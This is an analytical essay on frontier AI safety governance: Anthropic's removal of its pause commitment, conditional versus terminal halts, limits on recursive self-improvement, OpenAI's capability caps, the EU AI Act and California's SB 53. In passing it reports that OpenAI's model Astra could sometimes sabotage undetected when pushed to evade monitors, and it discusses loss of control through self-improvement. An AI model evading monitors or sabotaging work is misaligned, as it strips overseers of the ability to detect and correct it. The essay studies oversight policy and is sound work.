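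By May 2025 Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out what would happen if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If none was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Training could then resume even if the filters against misuse were unfinished. Anthropic thought it would rarely need to withdraw a model or delete weights.

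This was a conditional halt that Anthropic's own engineers could end, and at ASL-3 they finished the work early enough to avoid halting at all. The next level would have been much harder to meet because it required security against thieves working for a state.

### Why Anthropic removed it

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause. Anthropic's main justification, as Williams and Freund summarize it, was that the danger depends on what every frontier developer does. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

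Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on flaws in the policy's design. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and wrote that a voluntary pause had never been one of their main goals. He wanted them to make companies hurry to build safeguards and to give regulators working examples to copy. He thought they were doing neither at the upper levels. Anthropic's leaders believed their models might well cross the upper thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models' weights from states by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much.

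According to Karnofsky, work toward ASL-3 was urgent and focused, but ASL-4 was so daunting and abstract that staff could only try long shots or improve security gradually and hope the deadline was far away. He also felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed the upper thresholds, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

Karnofsky also did not expect a pause to be a useful alarm. He thought a company that stopped when it could no longer show that a model was safe, but before anyone could show that it was dangerous, would look alarmist, and that some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. He allowed that a unilateral pause might still be right in some circumstances, but thought nobody could define them reliably in advance.

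Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), preferred an open retreat to a promise Anthropic would break later, but insisted that Anthropic had broken a promise people relied on. The old escape clause depended on a rival lacking safeguards, whereas under the new policy, he argued, Anthropic is willing to reach a dangerous level first unless others have agreed to hold back. He also pointed out that only public anger enforced the old promise, and that Karnofsky was using that anger as another reason not to make promises.

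Commenters on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, made related objections, several of which Mowshowitz collected. Oliver Habryka recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but wanted Anthropic held accountable for breaking its promise. Another commenter, aysja, rejected the idea that removing the pause was a natural update to a document that Anthropic had always said would change. I.M.J. McInnis complained that Anthropic blamed a lack of political will while doing little to create it, and wanted its chief executive to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable.

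Some of this criticism is hard to dispute. In 2023 Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, conceded that the company and its staff, himself included, had made the early commitments sound much firmer than they should have.

Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively, then became more positive about it. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and removes a credible warning, because a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release will not cause the alarm that a pause would. But they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. They would have liked more firm promises in exchange, such as minimum staffing for the company's safety goals. They also worry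 that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

### Did the ladder remove the stop?

The removal of the pause only weakly supports the claim that safety levels turn stopping points into upgrade points. Anthropic foresaw that it could not complete the required tasks in time, which under its own rules meant stopping, and it changed the rules first. It did not reach a level and then treat the stopping point as a list of tasks. The safety levels therefore did include a stopping point, and Karnofsky felt pressure because he took it seriously.

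The company's main stated reason for removing the stop was competition, and Karnofsky adds that the stop depended on a target that looked out of reach. Both may be true. However, a company that simply wanted to keep selling better models could have given the same reasons, so outsiders cannot tell from the explanation what the motive was.

The episode does support the narrower conclusion that a conditional halt is easy to promise while a company expects to finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic announced no pause under its promise at ASL-3. Once the next upgrade looked impossible on schedule, the promise would have become much harder to keep, and it lasted less than a year longer.

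Chris Painter of METR drew almost the opposite lesson. According to Mowshowitz, he worried that moving away from fixed thresholds could produce a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. He saw the old levels as possible stopping points that the company was now giving up.

### Competition between developers

If developers continue because of competition, a red line would have failed too, and we would expect them to stop for longer when they have a secure lead or when their rivals also stop. A developer far ahead of its rivals would test this. If it still moved on as soon as it completed its list of safeguards, competition would not be a sufficient explanation, and the safety levels would be a more likely one.

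Competition does not rule out stopping. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some training for weeks after security incidents, though they faced the same rivals as when they passed capability thresholds with little or no interruption. This difference is consistent with graduated levels making companies less likely to stop, because no policy specified a next level for a model that broke into another company's systems. But companies might behave this way even without graduated levels, because an incident reveals an obvious fault to repair, while a test result is open to dispute.

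The slowdown over Astra is the most suggestive case. It was the longest recorded interruption to follow a capability finding, and it came at OpenAI's Critical level, for which the company had not specified safeguards in advance. With no list of safeguards to complete, OpenAI held back more of its work. But unspecified safeguards usually haven't been built either, and OpenAI had just suffered a serious breach. Either could explain the delay.

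In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important sacrifice. Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is the first that could plausibly meet that condition. The delay is evidence against explaining Anthropic's behavior purely by competition, but it doesn't support the old safety levels, because no policy required it.

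### Safeguards that were good enough

Perhaps developers continued because their safeguards were adequate, in which case stopping would have achieved little. This is most plausible for the 2025 releases, which followed months of preparation. Testing this requires a model that has passed a threshold but whose safeguards have clearly failed the required standard. If the developer stops, it was probably relying on its safeguards in the earlier cases, whereas if it relaxes the standard or continues anyway, it was not.

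The gaps later found in Anthropic's weapons filters and OpenAI's internal monitoring make the explanation less convincing, because each company had believed it met its level's requirements. An outside team that tested the safeguards before each release and published how often they failed would provide much better evidence. Someone would still have to decide what failure rate was acceptable, and Campos wanted companies to state that figure at the beginning.

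### Rules written by the companies they bind

Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether Anthropic had met the ASL-3 requirements. They also proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company with these powers can soften any rule, including a red line. If company control is the main cause, the same levels should produce more stops when an outside body classifies the models and controls the policy's text. In that case, a red line that a company writes for itself should also be as weak as graduated levels.

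Biology offers some evidence that well-established safety levels do not prevent work from being stopped when someone outside the laboratory has the authority to order it. When the US government paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014, scientists already had containment levels to follow, but officials who did not run the laboratories could still decide that those levels were not enough.

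Self-written rules also explain the removal of Anthropic's pause better than graduated safety levels do. Competition may have given the company a reason to drop the promise, but the company could do so only because it controlled the policy. If a statute had contained the same wording, Anthropic would have had to persuade a legislature to change it.

### Thresholds that move as models approach

A company can also avoid a stop by changing the threshold or its requirements shortly before a model reaches it. Companies would then declare fewer crossings than their models' capabilities warranted. If graduated safety levels were responsible, companies should instead declare crossings openly and then upgrade. Most of the known cases fit this second pattern, including Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's first High models and Astra, so moving thresholds cannot explain most of the record.

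Safety levels may explain part of the shift from stopping points to upgrade points. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security requirements just before it first needed them, and removed its lower threshold for AI research soon after a close ruling on it. But Thomas dated the first widely accessible staff discussions of something like version 3 to January 2025, more than a year before its release. So the rewrite was not a sudden reaction to one model, although the company had long expected models to cross the upper thresholds.

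Outsiders could test this explanation fairly easily by keeping a copy of each old policy and asking independent evaluators to apply its thresholds to every new model. If the old text often required a stop where the current text did not, revision would be responsible for the effect that critics attribute to the graduated safety levels.

### What an upgrade can achieve

The fair test of graduated safety levels is whether they lead a developer to reduce risk more than it otherwise would have. Upgrading safeguards and continuing development does not by itself show that the levels failed. Anthropic's stated aim in 2023 was to make powerful models safe to use, and someone who thinks the company should not build them at all disagrees with that aim, however well the levels work.

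Safety levels probably did turn a stopping point into an upgrade point at ASL-3. Karnofsky believed that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to misuse for weapons without a very similar policy. Researchers gave priority to the filters because a published level required them. Other teams then had to build the filters into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and get partner companies to run the filters too. Few of these people would have put this work first on their own. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the framework behind Anthropic's policy, had predicted this sort of urgency in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He also thought such policies made a pause more likely if the safeguards came too slowly, but this is harder to test now that Anthropic has removed its promise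 to pause.

Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, was not sure that the filters deserved all the effort. He also suspected that the focus on stopping thieves from copying the weights had distracted from less exciting security work that would have protected the company against many kinds of attack. A known next level can produce safeguards that would not otherwise exist, but it directs effort toward whatever the policy happens to specify. The experience with ASL-4 suggests that the level must also be achievable to have this effect.

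A policy whose only response is a total stop has a different weakness, because the developer may never declare that a model has crossed the line. Karnofsky described this pressure from inside Anthropic, where it came from the part of the company's safety levels that most resembled a red line. After Anthropic dropped the pause, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The declaration may have been easier because it no longer triggered a pause, though the company's AI research had also sped up by then.

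## Can a ladder end in a fixed stop?

A policy can combine the two designs, with graduated safeguards at the lower levels and a halt at the top. The developer then knows which safeguards to build as its models become more dangerous, and at what point more safeguards will no longer be enough. The halts that companies have written so far fall short of this because they are conditional, so a company that reaches the top level can let itself continue.

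The Seoul commitments of 2024 have this mixed form. Signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to describe the safeguards that would keep their models below those thresholds. In the extreme case, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk low enough. This stop is not necessarily permanent, because a company may release the model once it has improved its safeguards enough.

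The meaning of "could not" is also unclear. It might cover only safeguards that are impossible, or also those that would take three years and half the company's revenue. A company that wanted to continue could promise the expensive safeguard and carry on in the meantime. The promise not to "develop" a model also comes too late if the model already exists when it fails a test.

### How companies word the top level

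| Text | What triggers the halt | What stops | What ends the halt | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safeguards cannot keep the risk below the company's threshold | Development or deployment | Safeguards that can | Conditional |
| OpenAI, version 2, 2025 | A model reaches Critical | Further development | OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Conditional |
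| Meta, version 1.1, 2025 (replaced) | A model reaches Critical and the company cannot mitigate the risk | Development | A mitigation | Conditional |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, 2025 | A model crosses a red line | Development, deployment or both | Probably, a lower risk | Probably conditional |

OpenAI's framework describes the halt in almost the same words for all three of its dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves itself. The halt ends once someone has finished a document specifying the safeguards and OpenAI has judged those safeguards sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, but nobody outside the company has to agree.

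This arrangement is weakest for self-improvement. OpenAI says it worries that, at that level, research could speed up until its current oversight practices no longer catch new risks, including the risk of losing control of the system. Anyone who lifted the halt would be relying on the same oversight the halt is supposed to protect.

Meta's wording came closest to a fixed stop, since it would have stopped development permanently if nobody could ever mitigate a danger. But Meta itself decided whether a danger could be mitigated.

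The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI would suspend work if a model crossed what they call a "red line", but the suspension could end. The line marks a level of risk, so the model would presumably be permitted again if better safeguards brought its risk back below that level.

None of these is a fixed stop, because the developer could end each of them by putting its own safeguards in place. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence comes closer, but it has no levels below the prohibition.

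### Working through one clause

Suppose the company that built Alder, the invented model from earlier, adds a sentence to the top of its ladder: "If a model becomes capable of dangerous self-improvement, we will halt development until it is safe to continue." Two years later the company has a model called Rowan, which does much of its AI research. The clause doesn't specify what triggers the halt, who declares it, which activities stop, who may lift it and on what evidence, or what happens to rivals, all of which it must settle for the halt to hold.

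The trigger is "dangerous self-improvement", and Rowan could approach it for years without anyone having to say that the trigger had been met. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says its AI model Claude is helping to build the next* (2026) reported in September that Claude was leading 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, where "leading" meant that Claude could complete most of a given task from a high-level instruction. The company could call Rowan an assistant whether it led 26, 60 or 95 percent of this work.

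A firmer clause would describe a trial. Every three months, evaluators would give Rowan 1 percent of the computing power used in the company's last big training run and ask it to produce a small model. If Rowan's model beats the best one the company's researchers made with the same budget, and no person made a technical decision along the way, Rowan has crossed the line. The trial might not accurately predict what Rowan could do at full scale, but everyone would know whether Rowan had passed.

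If the company's own managers declare the crossing, they have a strong incentive to wait for one more test. Newman and colleagues point out that makers of food and medicines are not the only judges of their own products' safety, and argue that independent bodies should help set AI thresholds and monitor them. The clause could give the decision to evaluators who work inside the company but answer to a regulator. It also has to cover the period when a crossing is suspected but not confirmed. OpenAI took almost four weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical. The clause could start the halt on the day the evaluators can no longer rule out a crossing, so that training would not continue during a slow investigation.

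The word "development" is vague. The company could cancel the training of Rowan's successor and announce that it had halted development, while leaving Rowan to work on the research code for the model after that. Internal use matters more than public release for this danger, whereas release and theft matter more for a model that can help novices make weapons. The clause for Rowan should therefore prohibit both training any more capable model and using Rowan to improve AI capabilities. It could still allow safety tests on isolated computers, because otherwise nobody could gather the evidence needed to end the halt.

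The phrase "until it is safe to continue" makes the clause a conditional halt, and the company decides when the condition holds. Under a terminal halt, a regulator or legislature would have to change the rule after outside reviewers had examined the evidence. That evidence could be a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases for training an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that nobody planned. A halt that required a rigorous case could last for many years, or it could end early if the reviewers got tired of waiting and accepted a weaker one.

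The company cannot bind its rivals on its own. If its clause binds nobody else, a competitor can train a more capable model than Rowan within months, and the company will then have the same reason to rewrite its policy that Anthropic gave in February 2026. A law could bind every developer in a country, but the penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating. If being first is worth $10 billion to a developer even if it is caught, and inspectors would discover half of all secret training runs, cheating is profitable on average unless the fine is above $20 billion. Binding foreign developers would require an agreement between governments.

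A company can therefore write a terminal halt into its policy, but it cannot make that halt binding on its own, since it can always change the policy. Amodei, for example, believes that developers can build AI safely, and adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The trigger is a change in the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders, and they would be the ones to notice that change.

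### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's November essay mainly outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. The plan would let the government block risky training. Such a block would be a halt in the full sense, because the developer could not lift it alone. The halt could be conditional or terminal, depending on how the law was written. It would be conditional if the agency published a list of safeguards and had to let training resume once the developer had them, although someone other than the developer would check the list.

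Amodei's speed limit is a temporary restriction, neither a ladder nor a halt. He wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor does the same. He considers this dangerous and thinks no company should do it. But companies have used AI in small ways to improve AI for years, so he wants a rule that draws a line somewhere along a wide range of activities. Under the proposal, which Häggström quotes, for perhaps 60 to 90 days nobody could use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could make the period much longer.

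Requiring each model to wait before it helps with the next would limit how fast models could build on one another. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four successive models a year, and a 60-day wait would allow about six. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself as an experiment would allow about 26.

The rule would usually delay research by less than the full wait, because researchers could keep using older models. Suppose a new model would double a company's pace of research. During a 90-day wait, the company does the work it could have done in 45 days with the new model, so the rule delays it by 45 days. If the new model would make research ten times as fast, the delay is 81 days. The rule therefore has the advantage of being mild when AI adds little to research and becoming severe as self-improvement accelerates. The word "significantly" is its weak point, because a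 developer could train a series of models, each only a little better than the last, and argue that none had to wait. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full waiting period.

Häggström counts the waits differently, is unimpressed by them, and thinks Anthropic should stop altogether. He assumes that the company would go through six generations of models between the start of full self-improvement and the point where it could no longer stop its AI. Waits of 14 days per generation would add 84 days in total, while the waits that Amodei wants the law to require would add between 360 and 540 days.

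Amodei calls a general stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits are so large. The top level of his plan concerns one way of building AI and does not limit how capable AI may become.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already acknowledged that models able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that the company wanted AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their own successors. This plan to be ready for a halt leaves open who would call one, and Anthropic's own policy does not require a halt at its threshold for automated research.

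### OpenAI's rising limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarizes their two principles: developers should agree on limits, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold.

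This is a ladder of conditional halts, where meeting the condition at each limit moves the developer up to the next one. Altman and Brockman say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it, and that every leading developer should be willing to make this commitment. Never building it would be a permanent halt, but they tie that commitment to losing control, which nobody can observe in advance, and the rules a developer would actually follow are the movable limits.

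The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This is a sensible place to start because every later threshold relies on that monitoring. OpenAI has already found that Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be or whether a result like that would count as reaching it.

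They also named no enforcer and no penalty for a developer that ignored the limits. In a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI favors joint action by developers together with government measures that change incentives and make monitoring easier. It promises concrete proposals on pacing soon.

Enforcement is also a problem for Amodei's plan, though his plan at least includes an agency. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at an AI conference in October suggested limiting how intelligent future systems may become. He observed that the powers needed to enforce such a limit do not exist, that no single company or country could impose it, and that the US government actively opposed the idea. By then, the government had obtained an accord with AI leaders that it described as "morally binding". Members of Congress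 have since proposed bills that would let a regulator block dangerous models, but none has become law.

### Can anyone measure the cap?

OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the score depends on the probability it gave to the piece that came next. If that probability is always 1 in 8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options. If the probability is 1 in 2 at half the points and 1 in 32 at the rest, the perplexity is also 8, because the score uses the geometric average. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

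The measure is inexpensive and produces a single number, and engineers can track it during pretraining. A regulator could therefore order a stop before the model was finished, which isn't possible with a weapons-skills test that requires a completed model.

But a limit "relative to people" needs a point on the scale that corresponds to people, and skill at guessing the next word is not the skill people use to run a laboratory or break into a network. An official who sees perplexity fall from 8 to 7 cannot tell which new things the model can do. Developers can also make a model far more capable after pretraining, through reinforcement learning or better tools, without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Two models with the same score could therefore be on opposite sides of any sensible line.

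A cap can work with an imperfect measure if the measure only has to trigger closer inspection. A regulator could use perplexity to decide which training runs must pause for testing, then use the tests to decide whether they may continue. This approach still has all the difficulties of capability tests, but it prevents a developer from training far past the line before anyone inspects the model.

Another option is to regulate how companies build AI rather than how intelligent it is. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that full self-improvement is a more important and more tractable target than computing power, superintelligence or the amount of harm. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research even after AI can do every task someone can clearly specify, and he considers this bottleneck essential for control. In Anthropic's chart of its own research, the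 highest level of automation was still at zero.

A rule that people must remain in the process is closer to Schelling's "no gas" than any number on a scale. An inspector can look up who approved an experiment more easily than she can measure a model's intelligence. But a company could get around the rule by having someone approve everything. If one researcher signs off on 400 experiments in an eight-hour day, each gets a little over a minute, and the company can still claim that a human was involved. The rule would need a minimum standard of supervision, such as requiring the researcher to be able to explain why the experiment was run and what changed in the model as a result. Whether supervision meets that standard is still a matter of degree, but a much narrower one than what counts as "dangerous self-improvement".

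### What if only one developer stops?

A developer that stops alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that even a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and a 90-day wait would use up almost all of it. This may explain why Anthropic took on 14 days by itself and left the longer period to a law.

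Häggström thinks Anthropic's plan is likely to end in human extinction, and that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", the position that a halt is worthwhile partly because of how the public and governments would react. His conclusion follows easily if the company's own work is a likely cause of catastrophe, but it is much less compelling to someone who thinks the danger comes mainly from careless competitors, a view that Amodei's defense of staying in the lead depends on. Häggström and Amodei therefore disagree more about the size and source of the risk than about halts.

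Developers could avoid the problem with a promise that takes effect only when enough of them have made it. If five companies each agreed to a halt that would begin only once all five had signed, none would lose its position by signing first. They might need protection from competition law, which generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be policing itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for slowing it down. A halt that froze every developer in place would benefit the leader, so the leader should not choose when it begins.

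The remaining problem is developers abroad. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him that there are other ways to slow China down and that the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. This is a good reply for delays of weeks or months, but not for a terminal halt, which has no end date and would eventually outlast any lead. A country that adopts a fixed stop needs either an agreement with the others or a public that would accept falling behind.

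### Is a movable cap a cap?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Downes (2026) calls the two principles a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. If a limit rises whenever a developer produces enough safeguards, after ten years the limit is whatever level the developer has reached.

The part about human abilities could make this worse. Suppose the rule allows AI to be at most twice as capable as people, and counts what people can do with AI tools. Each new model then makes people more capable, which raises the limit for the next model, so no developer would ever have to break it. A limit of this kind has to compare AI with what people can do without it, or with what people could do at a fixed date.

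Demanding a limit that nobody can ever move is unreasonable, though. Any law can be repealed, and a limit chosen in 2026 will probably turn out to be in the wrong place. The important questions are who can move it and how hard that is. If the developers can raise their shared limit at a quarterly meeting, Downes is right. But suppose only a regulator can raise it, at most once a year, after publishing the evidence and hearing from opponents of the increase. A developer that reaches the limit in February then has to stop, and may not know for ten months whether it can continue.

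## Do laws and codes use single thresholds or tiers?

Most AI safety laws use a single threshold to decide which developers they cover, and leave those developers to write their own tiers. Few laws specify when a developer must stop. A legislature can choose a single threshold or tiers separately for coverage, duties and requirements to stop.

Legislators borrowed the tiers in these laws from company policies. Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the European Union.

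### Four categories of use in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts uses of AI into four categories. According to the European Commission, most systems, such as spam filters and video games, fall into the lowest category and face no new rules. The next category, which includes chatbots and deepfakes, requires disclosure so that people know they are dealing with a machine. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring loan applicants and assisting surgeons. Companies will have to assess the risks of these systems, log their activity and keep a person in charge of them. The Act prohibits practices in the top category, such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet.

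The top category is a red line for uses of AI. Social scoring, for example, is illegal whatever safeguards are in place. Software that reads emotions from faces is illegal in offices and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and is high-risk elsewhere. A model doesn't move into a higher category just by becoming more capable. Alder, the hypothetical model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, would not reach the top category through that ability alone.

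The EU amended the Act in July 2026. It added a ninth prohibition, effective December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. For now, the prohibitions and the disclosure rules apply, but the high-risk level between them does not.

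### A computing threshold for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Everyone who develops these models has duties on transparency and copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

A model belongs to the second group if it has "high-impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 29 days to do that many.

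Exceeding the computing-power threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. Its developer can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the stricter group, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists.

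Legislators intended to update the number. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, calls it an initial threshold that officials should adjust as methods and hardware improve, and supplement with capability tests. The Commission can change the number without a new act, but it was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026.

By July 2025, the EU's threshold was probably covering more models than its supporters wanted. That month, the independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code wrote, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising it, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption it creates, or adding criteria based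 on capability.

Over time, a fixed computing threshold can miss capable models and cover ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train today is above the EU's line of 10^25, but in two years a developer could build an equally capable one with about 3 × 10^24, well below the line. Meanwhile, as computing becomes cheaper, companies far behind the leaders could pass the line with unremarkable models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies three developments that undermine the threshold: greater efficiency, reinforcement learning, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one.

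### Tiers in the Code of Practice

The Act has no tiers above the systemic-risk threshold, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, does. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

Under the code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, a developer must define tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, though the developer may also consider the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. For each tier, the developer outlines the safeguards that tier would need. The developer can use other criteria for risks that tiers do not suit, except the four the code specifies: CBRN weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

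The tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. Developers therefore have to think about the next tier's safeguards before they need them, as Anthropic promised to do in 2023.

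The requirement ensures that there is always a tier above the one a model has reached, but it does not set a final tier. OpenAI's Astra, for example, reached the Critical level, which closely matches the highest cyberattack tier in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. If Astra has therefore reached that highest tier, the code requires OpenAI to define another one above it. OpenAI could make the new tier a red line by stating that nothing would make a model in it acceptable, but the code does not require this.

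The code contains a conditional halt, like those in company policies. A developer may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. The developer must also allow a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests underestimated it, or users get around the safeguards. The code does not set the size of this margin.

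Each developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making companies define their tiers in advance, because they then cannot adjust their risk tolerance just before a release. A developer can still revise its framework at that point, but it must record what it changed and why, which would make a convenient last-minute change easier to spot.

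Two other provisions of the code are stricter than many company policies. Before releasing a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the release and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. If one of those conditions later occurs, the office can hold the company to what it wrote. The code also requires companies to give independent evaluators access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, unless a similar model has already been shown to be safe.

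The code is more lenient on security. It follows the marginal-risk argument and does not require a developer to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

### Enforcement since August 2026

A company that underestimates its own risks may now face action from a regulator. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that, from 2 August 2026, the Commission could evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

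A developer cannot lift a restriction on sales by itself. How well the Commission can use that power depends partly on its staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. The experts who drafted the code had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, as Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed in response.

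Regulators can also escalate enforcement in steps, from questions to inspections, fines and removal from the market. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged the EU to use all of these powers. The signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or removed a model from the market under these rules by early December.

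### California leaves the tiers to companies

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) uses two thresholds to assign duties to developers. A developer is covered if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. It counts as "large" if it and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. All covered developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a safety framework.

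California's law requires a company's framework to explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Tiers are therefore optional, and a company with a single threshold can comply. The law does not specify what the thresholds should be or which safeguards should go with them.

SB 53 does not say when a developer must stop. But a large developer has to comply with its own framework, so if it committed to a halt there and kept going, California's attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer can change its framework whenever it likes, though, and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. Read literally, the law would let a company delete the commitment, release the model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later.

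The promises in the best-known company policies may not be legally enforceable. OpenAI's promise to halt at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote for regulators. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. To enforce OpenAI's promise, a prosecutor would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework counts as part of the company's legal framework.

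Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger its models pose. A start-up that spent $2 billion on training but had no revenue yet would have no duty to publish a framework, however capable its model was. Legislators acknowledged this gap in the law's findings, where they mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier but concede that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

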